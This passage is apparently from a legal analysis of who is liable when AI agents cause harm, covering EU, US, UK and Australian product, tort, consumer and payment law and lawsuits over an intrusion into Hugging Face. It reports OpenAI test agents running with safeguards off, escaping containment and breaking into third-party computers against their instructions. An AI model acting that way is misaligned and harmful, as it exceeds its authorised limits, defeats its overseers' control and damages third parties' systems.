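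The worker might also be able to sue the manufacturer of the control computer. A security weakness can make a product defective, and the manufacturer is no less liable because an attacker exploited it. The computer also failed to raise the alarm when the cooling stopped. If it was sold before December 2026, the old directive would apply, but that directive clearly covers physical equipment. An insurer that has already paid the worker may be able to take over the claim.

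Businesses can still sue in negligence, but the directive does not make it easier for them to claim. On its own, the directive gives the operator even less reason to take precautions than negligence law does. At a 2% yearly risk of a mass failure, injury claims would cost the operator an average of 10,000 euros a year, far less than the 200,000 euros for safeguards.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

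The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims by companies and claims against businesses that merely use AI, but it would not have introduced strict liability. National law would still have determined which kinds of loss a victim could recover.

The proposal's two main parts would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. For example, if the ticket seller had proved that the operator broke a relevant safety duty, the seller might not have had to prove that this caused the agent to break in. That could have helped a seller in France more than one in Germany, where victims often cannot recover purely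 economic loss. The disclosure rules might not have applied to a general-purpose agent told to earn money, because it might not have counted as high-risk.

The new product liability directive also leaves a gap for harm before release, because it covers only products that someone has put on the market or into service in the EU. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links this issue to recent incidents. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Hugging Face is a company, so the directive would not help it. A fault-based rule could cover such a case more easily.

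In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The product liability directive already covers such an explosion, so the comparison is of limited use. The more serious gaps are business losses, purely economic losses and harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover development and testing, which would address the last of these gaps.

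Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish politician, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies before harm occurs and does not give victims a general right to compensation.

### American product liability

US product liability law comes mostly from state courts. Sharkey (2024) describes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* how the law changed with new technology. After *MacPherson v. Buick* in the early twentieth century, people injured by a car could sue its manufacturer even if they had no contract with the company. Mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability, because consumers could not inspect a factory or prove what had gone wrong there.

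American courts have often treated software as a service, and people who provide services are usually liable only for carelessness. This rule protects professionals such as doctors and architects, who sell their judgement. Sharkey argues that it suits AI badly and that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Some courts have moved in that direction. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a companion chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output.

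The test for liability also depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands, and the manufacturer's care is irrelevant. A design defect affects every copy. In most states, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and some states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative existed. This is close to a negligence test. A claimant could argue that an agent that breaks its developer's rules departs from the intended design, but most courts would probably treat this as a design defect because all copies of a model are the same.

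Safer designs already exist, such as the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its own products. If an operator left out similar protection, the ticket seller and the cold store could both cite these designs as a practical alternative. Sharkey adds that the developer of a general model may be liable for supplying a defective component, even though another company built the final product.

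American law differs most from EU law in the losses it covers. It generally compensates damage to business property, so the cold store's owner could claim for the stock, in addition to the worker's claim for the injury. Together, these claims come to 400,000 of the 454,000 euros, though many states would reduce the owner's compensation because of the unchanged password. The ticket seller would still usually recover nothing because its loss is purely economic.

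The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would explicitly classify AI systems as products under federal law. Victims and public authorities could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other grounds. As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could help the ticket seller much more than existing law does. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it before then.

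### The UK's Consumer Protection Act

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the old European directive, and Great Britain does not have to adopt the new one. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it may not cover a subscription agent supplied without any physical object. If it does, the worker could claim for the injury. The Act excludes damage to business property, so it would again not cover the spoiled stock. It also would not cover the purely economic losses of the user and the ticket seller.

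In 2025 the Law Commission began a review of the Act, including how it should apply to software and AI. Its recommendations will not bind Parliament. Northern Ireland, which still follows some EU law on goods, must implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A worker injured by an agent in Belfast could therefore have a clear claim against its manufacturer, while one injured in the same way in Liverpool would first have to persuade a court that the agent was a product.

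### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability on people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. The table applies them to running a frontier agent, an agent built on one of the most capable models.

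| Factor | Argument that it qualifies | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| High risk to people, land or goods | GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 29.2% of one set of simulations | Those were hacking tasks with the filters off |
| Harm likely to be great | One fault can affect thousands of agents, and some can reach machinery | Most agents cannot injure anyone |
| Care cannot remove the risk | Developers cannot predict everything a model will do | Better containment would have prevented the known intrusions |
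| Not in common use | Few organisations run such models without safeguards | Very many people use ordinary agents |
| Unsuitable place | An agent on the open internet can reach countless strangers | Most agents need the internet to be useful |
| Dangers outweigh the value | An unreleased research model provides no direct service to the public | Tests reveal dangers before release, and agents do useful work |

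The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. His main reason is that even a careful developer cannot yet make such systems reliably safe. The third factor supports his argument, since liability without fault for dangerous activities is usually meant to cover the danger that remains after everyone has taken care.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), however, Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a company facing a cleanup claim after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that proper maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak. A defendant could similarly argue that proper care could have prevented OpenAI's missed warnings or the internet connection left open in Anthropic's tests, although admitting this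 would help the victim prove negligence.

Using a household agent to book travel probably does not qualify as a dangerous activity. A large test in which a company runs powerful hacking agents with their safeguards off and some route to the internet is a better candidate. Such tests are uncommon and could be very harmful, and containment has failed more than once. But the newer Restatement requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and a company could argue that stolen passwords and copied code do not count as physical harm.

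English law has an older rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Contractors built a reservoir for a mill owner without blocking disused mine shafts underneath, and water burst through them into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner was liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the rule, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land for an unusual purpose is liable if it escapes and damages a neighbour's property.

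English courts have narrowed this rule considerably, so it may not cover an AI agent that "escapes" from a test. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords required an exceptionally high danger and an extraordinary use of land, and treated the rule as protecting interests in land. The injured worker therefore could not use it. The cold store's owner could try, but would have to persuade a court that commands sent over the internet are a dangerous thing escaping from the operator's land.

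The ticket seller would be even less likely to recover. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), a virus allegedly escaped from a laboratory and infected cattle, which closed the local markets. Auctioneers who lost business could not recover under *Rylands* because the virus had not threatened their property. The High Court of Australia has since merged the *Rylands* rule into negligence, in a case about a fire that destroyed frozen vegetables.

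### The case against strict liability

One objection is that companies would face unlimited claims for uses they cannot list in advance. A carmaker knows roughly how people use cars, but a general-purpose agent can do almost anything a person can do with a computer. One faulty update could lead to thousands of claims at once, and insurers have little experience pricing that risk. Small companies might leave the market to a few very large ones.

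The EU's directive partly addresses this by limiting the types of damage covered, though not the amount. Strict liability for every financial loss would be a much greater burden. Legislators can also combine strict liability with compulsory insurance or a cap, although the directive forbids caps. Negligence damages are normally unlimited too, so strict liability mainly adds to the burden on companies that were careful or whose carelessness nobody could prove.

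Critics also worry that if the manufacturer always pays, users may have less reason to set a low spending limit or check what the agent is doing. A court can reduce a careless user's compensation for her own losses, but when her agent harms somebody else, the manufacturer has to pay the victim in full and may then try to recover some of the money from her. Users' weaker incentive to take care is a drawback of the rule, but it is more tolerable when the operator chose the default settings, because the operator can prevent many users' mistakes at once.

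The more general objection is that strict liability discourages useful products. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell showed that both negligence and strict liability can lead companies to take worthwhile precautions. The two rules differ in who bears the remaining harm, which affects how much companies engage in the activity.

Suppose safeguards costing 200,000 euros a year would cut the risk of the 30-million-euro failure from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall from 600,000 euros to 150,000, so the safeguards are worth buying. If the agent earns 300,000 euros a year before these costs, a careful operator that is liable only for negligence makes a profit of 100,000. That is less than the 150,000 euros of expected harm that remains. Under strict liability for all losses, the operator would bear that harm too and lose 50,000 euros a year on average, so it would have to improve, restrict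 or withdraw the agent.

That may be the wrong result if the agent has benefits that do not appear in its profits. If customers gain 100,000 euros more than they pay, the agent produces a net benefit of 50,000 euros a year after subtracting the remaining harm. But the operator could raise the price and keep selling the agent, so that customers pay for the risk. The objection is stronger when the benefits go to people who are not customers, because the operator cannot charge them.

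Strict liability also treats careful and careless companies alike, which seems unfair if the purpose is to assign blame. It is easier to defend if the purpose is to spread losses, since the operator can include the cost in every subscription while an injured worker cannot. Sharkey adds that product claims force companies to learn about risks that appear only after release, as such claims have done with medicines. Companies also cannot escape strict liability by avoiding tests, because they are liable whatever they knew.

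A narrower rule would avoid some of these difficulties. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A legislature could make such companies strictly liable, including for purely economic losses, when their agents break into computers, but leave bad purchases to consumer law. In the worked case, this rule would cover 22 million of the 30 million euros lost after the faulty update. At a 2% yearly risk, the operator's expected liability would be 440,000 euros a year, more than twice the cost of the safeguards.

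## Consumer law on the user's rights and the trader's duties

The user in the worked case has contracts with the operator and with the bank that issued her card, while the strangers harmed by her agent have neither. These contracts matter because negligence law and the EU's product liability directive usually leave purely financial losses, like her 4,000 euros, uncompensated. Consumer law restricts what a business can put into such contracts, and it also covers businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It does not protect a consumer from claims by strangers whom her own agent has harmed.

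A consumer is a person acting for purposes outside a trade or business. A user who one evening tells an agent to earn some money is probably still a consumer if the agent resells concert tickets, though the operator might argue that the user is in business. In *Petruchová* (2019), a case about where a student could sue her broker, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who trade currencies for profit can be consumers, even if they risk large sums. Someone who used agents to run a regular ticket business would not be a consumer.

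### What the operator owes its customer

A 2019 EU directive requires a digital service to do what the contract promises and to have the qualities, including security, that consumers can reasonably expect. An agent that spends money without permission probably does not meet this standard. The user does not have to explain what went wrong inside the model. If the fault appears during the subscription, the operator must prove that the service met the standard.

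The remedies are less generous. The user can demand a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, but these are worth very little on a subscription of 20 euros a month. To recover the 4,000 euros she needs damages, which the directive leaves to national law. Under German law, for example, she is entitled to damages unless the operator proves that it was not at fault.

Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader must perform a service with reasonable care and skill, so a customer has to prove carelessness. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, however careful the trader was. An AI agent sold by subscription has features of both, and courts have not settled which rules apply. A trader's statements to a customer about a service can also become part of the contract, so an operator that promised that its agent would ask before every payment would have to keep that promise.

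In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Coyle expects UK law to treat most of these errors as failures of performance. She points out that the usual remedies (repair, repeat performance or a price reduction) are often inadequate for expensive or irreversible purchases. But the Act also lets a consumer claim ordinary damages for breach of contract, so a user who can prove the breach and the resulting loss could recover much more than her subscription fee.

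Australian law is more favourable to the user. It counts software as goods, guarantees that goods are of acceptable quality and lets consumers claim reasonably foreseeable losses. In *ACCC v Valve* (2016), the Federal Court applied this guarantee to an American online seller of computer games that had told customers they had no right to a refund. The United States has no equivalent federal guarantee for digital services, so American users depend mainly on their contracts and state law.

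### Terms that shift the risk to the user

Companies that supply AI often use their terms of service to limit their liability. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024, for example, offered its services "as is", meaning without any promise of quality, and capped its liability at the greater of 100 dollars or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The table compares how four legal systems would probably treat such clauses in consumer contracts.

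| Clause | EU | UK | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service comes "as is" | No effect, unless the user separately accepted a specific shortcoming | Cannot remove the duty of care or the quality standard | Often valid | Cannot remove the guarantees |
| Liability capped at a year's fees | Not binding if unfair | Depends on whether the agent is a service or digital content | Usually valid | Cannot limit liability under the guarantees |
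| The user answers for everything the agent does | Probably unfair if it covers the operator's own failures | Probably unfair, as in the EU | Often valid between the parties | Cannot remove the guarantees; may also be unfair |
| Disputes go to private arbitration | Often unfair | Automatically unfair for claims up to £5,000 | Usually valid | May be unfair |

In the EU and the UK, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually remains in force.

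The cap is the most important clause in this case because it would limit the user, who pays 20 euros a month, to a claim of about 240 euros. If a UK court classed the agent as digital content, the cap could not restrict her claim for poor quality. If the court classed it as a service, the cap could not stop her recovering the price she had paid, but a cap above that price would be valid if it were fair.

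An operator could argue that a cap on its liability is fair because it cannot charge 20 euros a month and insure every user against any loss an agent might cause. The user could reply that the operator chose to let the agent pay without asking her, and that a spending limit would have cost very little. Her reply is stronger for losses that such a limit would have prevented, but weaker if the operator offered one and she switched it off.

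Courts generally do not review the fairness of terms that set out a contract's main subject matter if the wording is clear and, in the UK, also prominent. An operator could argue that this rule protects the clause making the user responsible for everything her agent does, because acting for the user is the service it sells. But the clause decides who pays when the service fails, which is different from describing the service. A court could fairly hold the user to a purchase that went wrong because she gave the agent the wrong shoe size, without making her pay for a fault in an update.

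American courts are more willing to enforce such terms, although they can refuse to enforce grossly unfair ones. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld a clause that required consumers to arbitrate individually and barred them from suing as a group. Few people would arbitrate alone over a small loss. By contrast, Australia's High Court held in *Karpik v Carnival* (2023) that a waiver of group claims in a cruise passenger's contract was unfair.

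### Whether the user authorised the payments

A bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. Under UK law, as Coyle explains, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with her bank, usually by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. A user who approves a payment this way is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI chose the goods and filled the basket. The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment properly, and it has to prove any accusation that the user was fraudulent or grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary slip.

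EU law is similar. Both systems usually require strong customer authentication for online card payments, such as a password plus a code sent to the customer's phone. Some small and low-risk payments are exempt. In the EU, the low-risk exemption covers payments of up to 500 euros, so an agent relying on it would need at least eight payments to spend 4,000 euros.

In the worked case, the user saved her card to pay for a subscription. She did not agree to buy tickets or rent servers, and she was asleep when the agent paid. The payments therefore look unauthorised, and saving a card with a reputable business is hardly gross negligence. This would be less certain if she had allowed the agent to read the codes on her phone. Coyle cites decisions of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between banks and customers. These decisions indicate that a customer who gives someone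 unrestricted access to a card and PIN may have authorised what that person spends.

If she had told the agent to buy whatever it needed, the bank could argue that this general permission covered every payment. But under European payment law, a payer who authorised a card payment without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if it was more than she could reasonably have expected. A user who gave a vague permission might rely on this rule, although the bank could reply that the agent, acting for her, had the exact price before each payment.

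An agent can also pay a fraudster. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many customers whom criminals trick into making bank transfers. Coyle points out that this scheme is poorly suited to cases where the criminal deceives the agent, because the payment may be formally authorised even though the customer made no judgement. Concepts such as deception and reasonable care depend on a person having decided to pay. Unless the rules change, she expects that some of these losses will not be covered by payment law, consumer law or product liability.

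In the United States, a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use depends heavily on the type of card. Federal law limits it to 50 dollars for credit cards, but the limit does not apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights, and he charged about 89,000 dollars for flights it had not approved. The company had to pay because sellers could reasonably think he was allowed to use the card. A card issuer could similarly argue that a user who lets an AI agent use a card must pay for purchases the user did not approve.

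The American rule for debit cards is harsher. If a customer gives someone her card or code, that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them, even if the person exceeds her instructions. The user in the worked case might therefore get her money back from a European bank but not from an American one. Many Australian banks follow a voluntary code that treats a payment as authorised if someone made it with the customer's knowledge and consent, so a customer there could make a similar argument about how far her consent went.

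### When a business's agent harms its customer

A consumer may also lose money because of an agent that a business uses. Suppose a shop's refund agent overlooks a generous returns policy and rejects 3,000 valid claims. The shop cannot blame the software or its supplier. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published on 9 March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if someone else designed or provided it.

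English law does not impose vicarious liability for AI, but consumer statutes place the duty on the business itself. The shop broke its contracts and may have misled its customers, so nobody needs to show that the agent committed a wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had the same practical result after the airline's chatbot gave a customer false information.

The guidance tells businesses to do four things:

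- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and avoid overstating what it can do;
- train and test the agent so that it respects refund rights and does not mislead;
- have people check its work regularly;
- correct faults quickly, especially if the agent deals with many or vulnerable customers.

The CMA can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and may be able to make it compensate customers. The CMA's guidance on AI agents does not bind courts, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but it indicates how the CMA is likely to use its powers.

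In 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay a penalty of 44.7 million Australian dollars for misleading consumers. Trivago claimed to help people find the cheapest rooms, but its ranking algorithm gave great weight to how much the hotel booking sites paid it. Trivago's software was much simpler than an agent, but an agent that steers users towards products whose sellers pay its operator would raise the same issue.

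The company that supplies a consumer's own agent is also a business dealing with that consumer. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published with the guidance, illustrates this relationship with a hypothetical shopping and finance agent that switches energy suppliers, cancels subscriptions and makes purchases. The paper warns that such an agent may not be a "faithful servant", because commercial incentives could lead it to choose products that suit its operator better than its user. It suggests compulsory confirmation for high-risk actions, detailed logs and clear liability if the agent exceeds its instructions.

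The paper lists that last item as a safeguard for businesses to adopt, and does not say that the law already makes the operator liable in every such case. The law firm Bristows adds in its *Spotlight on agentic AI* that the CMA does not discuss whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense. The CMA's guidance is therefore clear about a shop whose agent wrongly refuses a refund, but says much less about a consumer whose agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop.

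### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

EU law has a similar gap. In July 2026, the law professor Christoph Busch published a paper on agents and EU consumer law for the think tank CERRE. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* summarises his conclusion that existing rules give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller bears the loss when an agent makes a bad purchase. EU law also requires online buyers to expressly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay, and nobody has settled whether an agent can do this for them.

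On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text before it can become law. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). The whole act is expected to be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to a timetable cited in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments.

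Article 26 of the proposal concerns agents that make contracts for consumers. The user would have to choose one of three settings when she first used the agent, according to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry published by Legal 500. The agent could ask her to confirm every contract, ask only about contracts that meet criteria she has set, such as a price limit, or make contracts without asking. She could change the setting at any time. The provider would also have to send her a lasting record of her choice, according to Dolejš's Czech news report *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. That record could help settle a dispute about whether she had authorised a payment.

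An agent would also have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract and ask the user to confirm, even if the user had chosen full autonomy. If a ticket site paid the provider a commission, the agent could not buy tickets there while the user was asleep. William Fry's lawyers observe that this favours agents funded by subscriptions over those funded by commissions. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so an agent that invests a user's savings would need other rules.

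These duties would probably have prevented the spending in the worked case if the user had asked to confirm purchases. They would protect her less if she had chosen full autonomy, although according to the proposal's recitals, using an agent does not waive consumer rights. Breaking the new duties would count as an unfair commercial practice. EU law already gives consumers remedies for such practices, including damages, so a user whose operator never offered her that choice could have a better claim. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries.

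### What the user owes to strangers

The operator's terms do not bind the ticket seller or the cold store, and being a consumer does not lower the user's standard of care in negligence or limit the damages. If she carelessly lets an agent damage somebody's goods, she may have to pay in full, even if she was using it at home for an ordinary errand. In the worked case she is probably not liable, because she was not careless.

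*Amazon v. Perplexity*, the dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent, has since moved responsibility towards users. According to William Fry's article, a federal appeal court cancelled Amazon's injunction about three months before the Commission's proposal. On the evidence so far, the court decided that a customer who sends an agent to Amazon is the one accessing its systems under the US hacking statute.

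The ruling helps companies that supply agents and could expose their customers to liability. But the customers in that case had told the agent to shop on Amazon, while the user in the worked case did not direct hers to enter the ticket seller's system, and the statute still requires intentional access. The ruling would matter more to a user who told an agent to keep using a site after the owner had banned it.

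A contract claim by the ticket seller could be more dangerous for her than a negligence claim, because contract law compensates purely financial loss. Suppose the agent had first opened an account with the seller in her name and accepted its ban on automated purchases. The seller could then claim that she had broken the contract. She could reply that she never allowed the agent to accept those terms, or that a particular term was unfair. Her first argument would be much weaker if she had ratified the purchase by trying to resell the tickets.

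Consumer law can help the user indirectly after she has had to compensate a stranger. If the operator broke its contract with her, she may be able to claim that payment as part of her own loss, and the rules on unfair terms limit the operator's use of a liability cap. Those rules could also defeat a clause requiring her to indemnify the operator for damage caused by its own faulty update. However, the stranger does not have to wait for her dispute with the operator to end, and she bears the risk that the operator cannot pay.

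### The worked case

When the user finds the payments in the morning, she should report them to her bank at once, block the card and tell the operator. She should also keep the operator's messages and the agent's log, and she should not use the tickets. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not cover the tickets, because EU and UK law exclude events on a fixed date.

In the EU and the UK, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud. If the bank refuses, she can complain to it and then, in the UK, take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. She will probably get back all 4,000 euros, but the result depends on the permission she gave.

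| Permission | Claim against the bank | Claim against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved only for the subscription, as in the worked case | Probably 4,000 euros | Needed only if the bank refuses |
| Purchases allowed up to 500 euros in total | Perhaps 3,500 euros | Any part of the 3,500 that the bank does not refund |
| Purchases allowed without a limit | Probably nothing, unless the amount was more than she could reasonably expect | Up to 4,000 euros if the agent was defective or the operator careless; 240 if a cap is valid |

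A British user who paid for the subscription by credit card may also have a claim against the card company. If a single purchase costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000, the card company generally shares the seller's liability for breach of contract, which can include losses larger than the price. She might therefore be able to claim the ticket money from the card company if she paid £200 for a yearly subscription, but not if she paid £17 a month.

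If she has to sue the operator, her claim is small enough for simplified court procedures. England's small claims limit is normally £10,000, and the EU has a procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. She would have to prove her loss and subtract anything she had earned from the purchases. An American user whose contract requires arbitration might have to bring the same claim individually and in private.

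After the faulty update, refunds could return most of the 8 million euros to the 2,000 users, but the operator would not necessarily pay for them. Card companies' rules often let a bank reclaim a disputed payment from the business that received it, so honest ticket sites and server companies could lose the money instead. Unless they or the banks can recover it from the operator, the refunds give the operator little reason to prevent further unauthorised purchases.

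## The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion give courts an early chance to decide who is liable when AI agents break into a third party's computers. The plaintiffs are state attorneys general and campaigning groups, not Hugging Face. They mainly want to change how AI companies work, and they do not claim damages. All the cases in the table were at an early stage in early December 2026, and the plaintiffs had yet to prove their allegations.

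| Date (2026) | Who acted | Against | Legal basis | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices and public nuisance | A temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based partly on a hacking law | An injunction |
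| Reported 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Investigation of possible harm to consumers | Information |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Five AI companies | Unfair competition | A halt to the development of new models |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition | An injunction, removal of the danger, surrender of profits and penalties |

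### The nonprofit's hacking claim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of breaking section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them to be accessed. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code such as a virus.

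The wording on causing access helps LASST because OpenAI ran the agents, even if no employee chose the target. Knowledge is much harder to prove. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argues that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points out that OpenAI switched off safeguards against hacking and gave agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. The company also resumed testing two days after taking the compromised internal service offline.

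These facts are good evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape. They are weaker evidence that anyone there knew the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems, so this claim is most likely to fail for lack of proof of knowledge. Because this is a civil case, LASST only has to prove knowledge on the balance of probabilities. But mishandling an alert would not be enough to show wilful blindness, which requires someone to have deliberately avoided the truth.

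Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their instructions. LASST would probably win on this point if a court treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's. California's section 1714.46 bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not attribute an AI's state of mind to a company. OpenAI could also argue that the section does not apply to this case, because it covers AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff" and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

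LASST also claims that OpenAI's conduct is unfair, which it can argue without showing a crime or proving knowledge. According to Lotz, LASST objects to OpenAI "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. On this view, OpenAI creates a danger and leaves others to pay for protection against it.

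The weak point of this second claim is the word "unfair", which California courts define in different ways. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others look for a breach of an established public policy. OpenAI can reply that testing a model without safeguards reveals dangers before release. That is a good reason to run such tests, but it does little to justify running them with a route to the internet and nobody acting on alerts.

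### How LASST argues that it suffered a loss

Section 502 gives standing (the right to bring a particular claim to court) to the owner or lessee of a computer or data who suffers damage or loss. LASST owned nothing that the agents attacked, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a claimant can use a breach of almost any other law to show that a practice is unlawful.

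Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused it by threatening small businesses over trivial breaches and demanding settlements. Voters then limited private claims to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were suing over. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to LASST, its employees put other projects aside for "dozens of hours" to explain the intrusion to officials, campaigners and the public. LASST had given three such briefings.

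The best precedent for LASST is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association said it had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to a health insurer's policy on referring patients. The California Supreme Court held that diverting paid staff could count as a loss if the organisation was responding to a threat to its existing mission and the work was separate from preparing a lawsuit.

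LASST's loss is smaller, and giving briefings about dangerous technology is close to what such a group normally does. OpenAI could argue that the briefings were LASST's usual work on a new subject, or that they helped prepare the case. LASST would need records showing which projects its staff put aside. OpenAI could also challenge LASST's standing, but after *Aetna*, standing is probably a smaller obstacle than proving OpenAI's knowledge.

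### Why LASST asks for an order and no damages

Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can get an injunction and restitution, but not damages, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). Restitution is the return of money or property that the defendant took from the claimant. OpenAI took nothing from LASST, so LASST cannot get restitution.

The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would encourage OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. He also wants legal ways to trace harm caused by an agent back to a responsible person or company.

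Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, so LASST has to show that another break-in is likely. LASST cites a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI can answer that its new safeguards have reduced the risk.

The wording of the proposed order is another difficulty. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The law already forbids this, and judges often dislike injunctions that only tell a defendant to obey the law. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the July intrusion while it was happening, the company would not have broken this order. An order requiring OpenAI to disconnect risky tests from the internet, and to stop them after a serious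 alert, would probably prevent more harm and be easier to enforce.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the intrusion "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response, but he called the lawsuit "completely without merit". His statement did not address the individual claims. OpenAI's best answer to the hacking claim is probably that none of its staff intended the access or knew about it. Section 1714.46 does not forbid that defence, because the defence concerns what people at the company knew.

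### California's public nuisance claim

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law. He does not have to show that the state lost money. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

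A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or a usable road. In California, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a typical example. Public authorities can ask a court to order abatement, which means removing the danger.

States have had mixed success using the old law of nuisance against modern products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it could poison children. The companies had to pay to remove the danger from many older houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it did not think nuisance law should govern the sale of lawful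 products.

California's case is stronger in one respect than the cases against the paint and drug companies. Those companies had sold their products, which other people then used, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself in its own tests and could have switched them off.

The claim is most likely to fail because the state cannot show interference with a right the public shares. The agents broke into particular computers, and an attack on a company's servers is normally a wrong to that company. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data, so its many users may have suffered very little. Bonta responds that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they usually want good evidence that the harm is coming. OpenAI will say it has since made its tests safer.

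### Misleading assurances about safety

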